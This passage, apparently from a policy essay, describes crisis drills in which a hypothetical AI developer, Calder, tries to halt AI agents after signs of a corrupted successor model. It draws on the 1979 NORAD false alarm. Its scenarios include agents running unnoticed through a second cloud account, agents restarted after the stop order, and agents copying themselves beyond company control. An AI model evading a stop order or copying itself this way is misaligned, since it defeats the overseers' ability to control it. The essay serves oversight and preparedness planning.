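The official's request is realistic too. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the White House has a voluntary framework under which the government can get up to 30 days of early access to new models. Calder 6 is unfinished and may be faulty, so the company needs to decide whether that arrangement applies. Anthropic's agenda includes the question of whether an AI crisis would need hotlines between companies and governments, or between companies. The exercise tests this in a simple way, by checking whether Calder's chief executive can verify the caller's identity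 and knows whom to call back.

Evaluators measure four things, with all times counted from Tuesday's report.

| Measure | Target | Weak performance | Strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours until someone records that the threshold may have been crossed | 4 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Hours until a quorum meets | 10 | 27 | 8 |
| Hours until the stop order takes effect | 12 | 31 | 9 |
| Share of agents actually stopped | 99% | 71% | 99.4% |

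In the weak performance, the head of measurement forwards the report without comment. The safety officer opens it at 16:00, after the engineer calls about the faulty data. Three directors send deputies to an evening call, but the deputies can't vote. Reassured by the assistant's summary, everyone agrees to wait until morning. A quorum finally meets at noon on Wednesday and discusses the rival for an hour. At 14:00, after the contingency inject, it orders a stop. The engineers then need two hours to find a colleague with permission to carry out the order.

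In the strong performance, the head of measurement calls the safety officer at 10:30 on Tuesday. The safety officer asks the directors to be available that afternoon and confirms the meeting when the company's own estimate arrives. Three directors join the call at 17:00. One asks who produced the assistant's figure, and the engineer's sample settles the matter. They order the stop at 17:30, and it takes effect by 18:00. The next morning they decide that the rival's model is no reason to restart, and they tell the official what they have stopped and what they still don't know.

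If research were moving at ten times today's pace, the weak company would make almost 13 days' worth of progress before its order took effect, compared with less than four for the strong one. The weak company would also have 580 agents still running.

The company might not know about all of its agents. Suppose its control panel lists 1,500 agents and shows that 1,420 of them, or 95%, have stopped. The evaluators check the computers' own records and find another 500 still running, which agents had launched through a second cloud account, so only 71% have stopped. Any live test should get the total from a source other than the system that sends the stop command, because the agents missing from that system's list are the ones the company most needs to find.

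The evaluators shouldn't average the four results, because a company could score well by holding meetings quickly and still leave hundreds of agents running. They should also be cautious about a single pass. A company with only a 50% chance of assembling its directors on time might well pass one exercise, but it would pass three in a row only about one time in eight.

Calder should later run an innocent version of the drill, in which a new counting method explains the jump and the suspicious data never reached the successor. A strong team would still call the meeting, then find the cause and carry on, or restart quickly if it had already stopped. If the team stops everything for a week in both versions, it has learned only to pass exercises, and its managers will probably ignore the next warning because the last one stopped work for so long.

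The weak company's repairs might look like this:

| Problem | Who fixes it | Deadline | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control panel missed 500 agents | Head of infrastructure | 10 days | Repeat the live test |
| A scheduler restarted 80 agents | Head of infrastructure | 10 days | Repeat the live test |
| Deputies couldn't vote | Company secretary | 14 days | Call a meeting of deputies without warning |
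| The safety officer overlooked the report | Head of measurement | 3 days | Hide another jump in a routine report |
| Directors accepted the AI's summary | Safety officer | 7 days | Send another wrong summary in a later exercise |

Missing a deadline should have a consequence. Calder's board could decide beforehand that nobody may expand the use of Calder 6 until the live test reaches 99%. Without such a rule, the head of infrastructure would have to compete for engineers with every project that earns money.

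### How drills go wrong

An exercise is much less useful if players know the answer. FEMA therefore gives players a plan that omits the scenario, and reserves the details for controllers and evaluators. Complete secrecy may be hard at a developer because the few people who understand the systems well enough to write a good scenario may also be the people it should test. The company can ask an outside evaluator to write the critical injects and change the figures on the last day. Players who perform much better on the planned parts than on the late changes have probably memorized a script.

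Senior leaders may send deputies because they are busy or don't want to fail in front of subordinates. The leader then misses the practice, and the exercise is misleading if the deputy lacks the leader's authority, as in Calder's weak performance. Deputies should take part in some exercises, since a chief executive may be on a plane during a real crisis, but the planners should decide this in advance and give deputies the powers they would actually have. If a director who agreed to play doesn't appear, the evaluators should record the absence and leave the seat empty.

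It is easy to postpone repairs once a drill is over, as Britain did after Exercise Cygnus. A developer can reduce this risk by setting the date of the repeat test before the first exercise begins, and by having the outside evaluator report unfinished repairs to the board. The board should also see the old failures at the start of each new exercise, so that it is embarrassing if one recurs.

If a drill message about a corrupted successor leaked without its label, it might frighten investors or the public. The after-action report could be even more sensitive because it describes real weaknesses, such as the cloud account that the stop command missed. FEMA suggests announcing an exercise beforehand without revealing the type of hazard, and keeping journalists out of sensitive discussions. A company could do both, then publish its scores and repair deadlines but give the technical details only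 to the board, the evaluator and the regulator. RAND's after-action reports, such as the one by Smith and colleagues, show that organizers can publish useful findings without revealing which participant said what.

Companies may also use drills as publicity. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that developers appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Axios report on developers' private planning for a catastrophe, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), similarly found that executives wanted to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to afterward.

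A company's self-interest alone isn't a reason to dismiss its drill, which can still find a real fault. It is better to judge the drill by whether the company committed to its targets and to publication before it knew the result. Outsiders can't judge a drill from a press release that reports only that leaders "successfully completed" it, with no times or list of failures.

### Exercise messages that people take for real

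On November 9, 1979, a simulated missile attack appeared on live American warning screens. The error occurred at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained it to President Carter in a memo in the archival file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

Staff had no immediate way to tell that the attack was false, so they correctly began emergency procedures. Within a minute, officials at other command centers noticed contradictions. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have picked them up detected nothing, and satellites that were working normally had recorded no launches. Officials concluded that the attack was false less than six minutes after the first alert.

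According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the exercise had by then caused ten fighters to take off, along with the plane from which a president could command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had taken off and that nobody had raised the alert level of American nuclear forces. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter several days later that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

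NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD responded by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating first and warning everyone concerned. That was sensible, but because NORAD didn't know how the simulation had reached the display, it couldn't be sure the new rule would prevent it from happening again.

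AI systems can create new ways for a drill to be mistaken for a real event. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example in which one AI assistant summarizes a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The word "exercise" disappears along the way. An officer then sees three reports that agree with one another and doesn't realize that all three come from the same invented event.

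At Calder, an agent that reads workplace messages might halt the real training run after seeing the drill's order to stop work on the successor. Another might tell a customer that the company has found corrupted data. A label at the top of an email won't prevent these mistakes if an AI summarizes the email and leaves the label out.

Eurasia Review proposes labeling exercise information so that the labels remain when it is summarized or exported, and granting access permissions that cover only the exercise and expire when it ends. It also suggests removing a label to see whether other safeguards catch the mistake. Calder could try this before its main exercise by sending one harmless, unlabeled message to a test inbox and checking how far its agents pass it on.

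In 1979, officials could check their screens against independent sensors, and a developer needs an equivalent. Before anyone takes a drastic real action during an exercise, they should confirm the danger through a source that the exercise staff can't write to, such as the live computing records. This check has to be quick, because if it took hours, a company might ignore a real emergency that began during an exercise.

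People outside the exercise can misread it too. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual precautions. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise hid preparations for an attack, though how many shared that fear was uncertain. A government rehearsing an intelligence explosion could cause similar alarm if a rival saw it suddenly restrict data centers and summon AI executives. Telling the rival beforehand would reveal something about the government's plans, but the date and general purpose are probably worth sharing.

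### The danger of false reassurance

The most important objection to these drills is that they could make a dangerous course look manageable. A board that has watched its staff stop 99% of the agents in nine hours may feel comfortable handing more research to AI. It could also show that result to a regulator considering stricter rules.

The 1979 error gives some support to this worry. Brown admitted to Carter that people had made mistakes and that the system needed work, but he found "overall considerable reassurance" in how it had performed. Three more false alerts followed within about seven months. Brown still argued that human judgment would prevent a disaster. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticized this kind of optimism, arguing that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political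 crisis, and that defense officials had convinced themselves the system was "foolproof."

Drills may be especially prone to this problem because planners choose scenarios that players can handle. FEMA's exercise objectives have to be achievable, and its scenarios are supposed to let participants meet them. That makes sense for training firefighters, but if an intelligence explosion turned out to be impossible to control after a certain point, an exercise designed around achievable objectives would never show it.

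In a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that there is extensive work on preventing AI systems from operating outside human control, but very little on what to do once one does. A drill that ends with staff containing a rogue system may therefore depend on methods that nobody has shown to work.

These are good reasons to limit what a company may conclude from a drill. A failure is strong evidence that the company would struggle in a crisis, since it is unlikely to do better there than it did against harmless agents in calm conditions. A pass shows only that it coped with one version of the problem. The board should let a failed drill delay an expansion of AI research, but it shouldn't treat a pass as a reason to approve one, which would still need a safety case with its own evidence.

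Planners can also look for the point at which oversight breaks down. Suppose Calder's committee needs five days to review each major change to a successor. In an exercise with four rounds, a change arrives every 30 days in the first round, then every 15, every seven and every three. The committee keeps up until the last round, when unread cases start to pile up. Calder then knows that its current review process fails somewhere between one change every seven days and one every three. It could promise to slow its research before changes arrive more than once a week.

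Planners should include at least one scenario the players can't win. In Calder's case, the stop order might come after agents have copied themselves to computers the company doesn't control. The players would find that every remaining option depends on someone else, and that the last decision fully within their power came weeks earlier. Contrary to the objection, leaders who have been through that exercise may be more willing to stop early, though nobody has tested this.

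Refusing to hold drills would not by itself make AI research slower or safer. The objection to drills is more convincing when a company or government offers them in place of something stronger, such as independent inspections or an enforceable limit on training. A legislator who hears that a developer has passed its drill should ask what result would have made the developer stop, and whether it wrote that down before the drill began.
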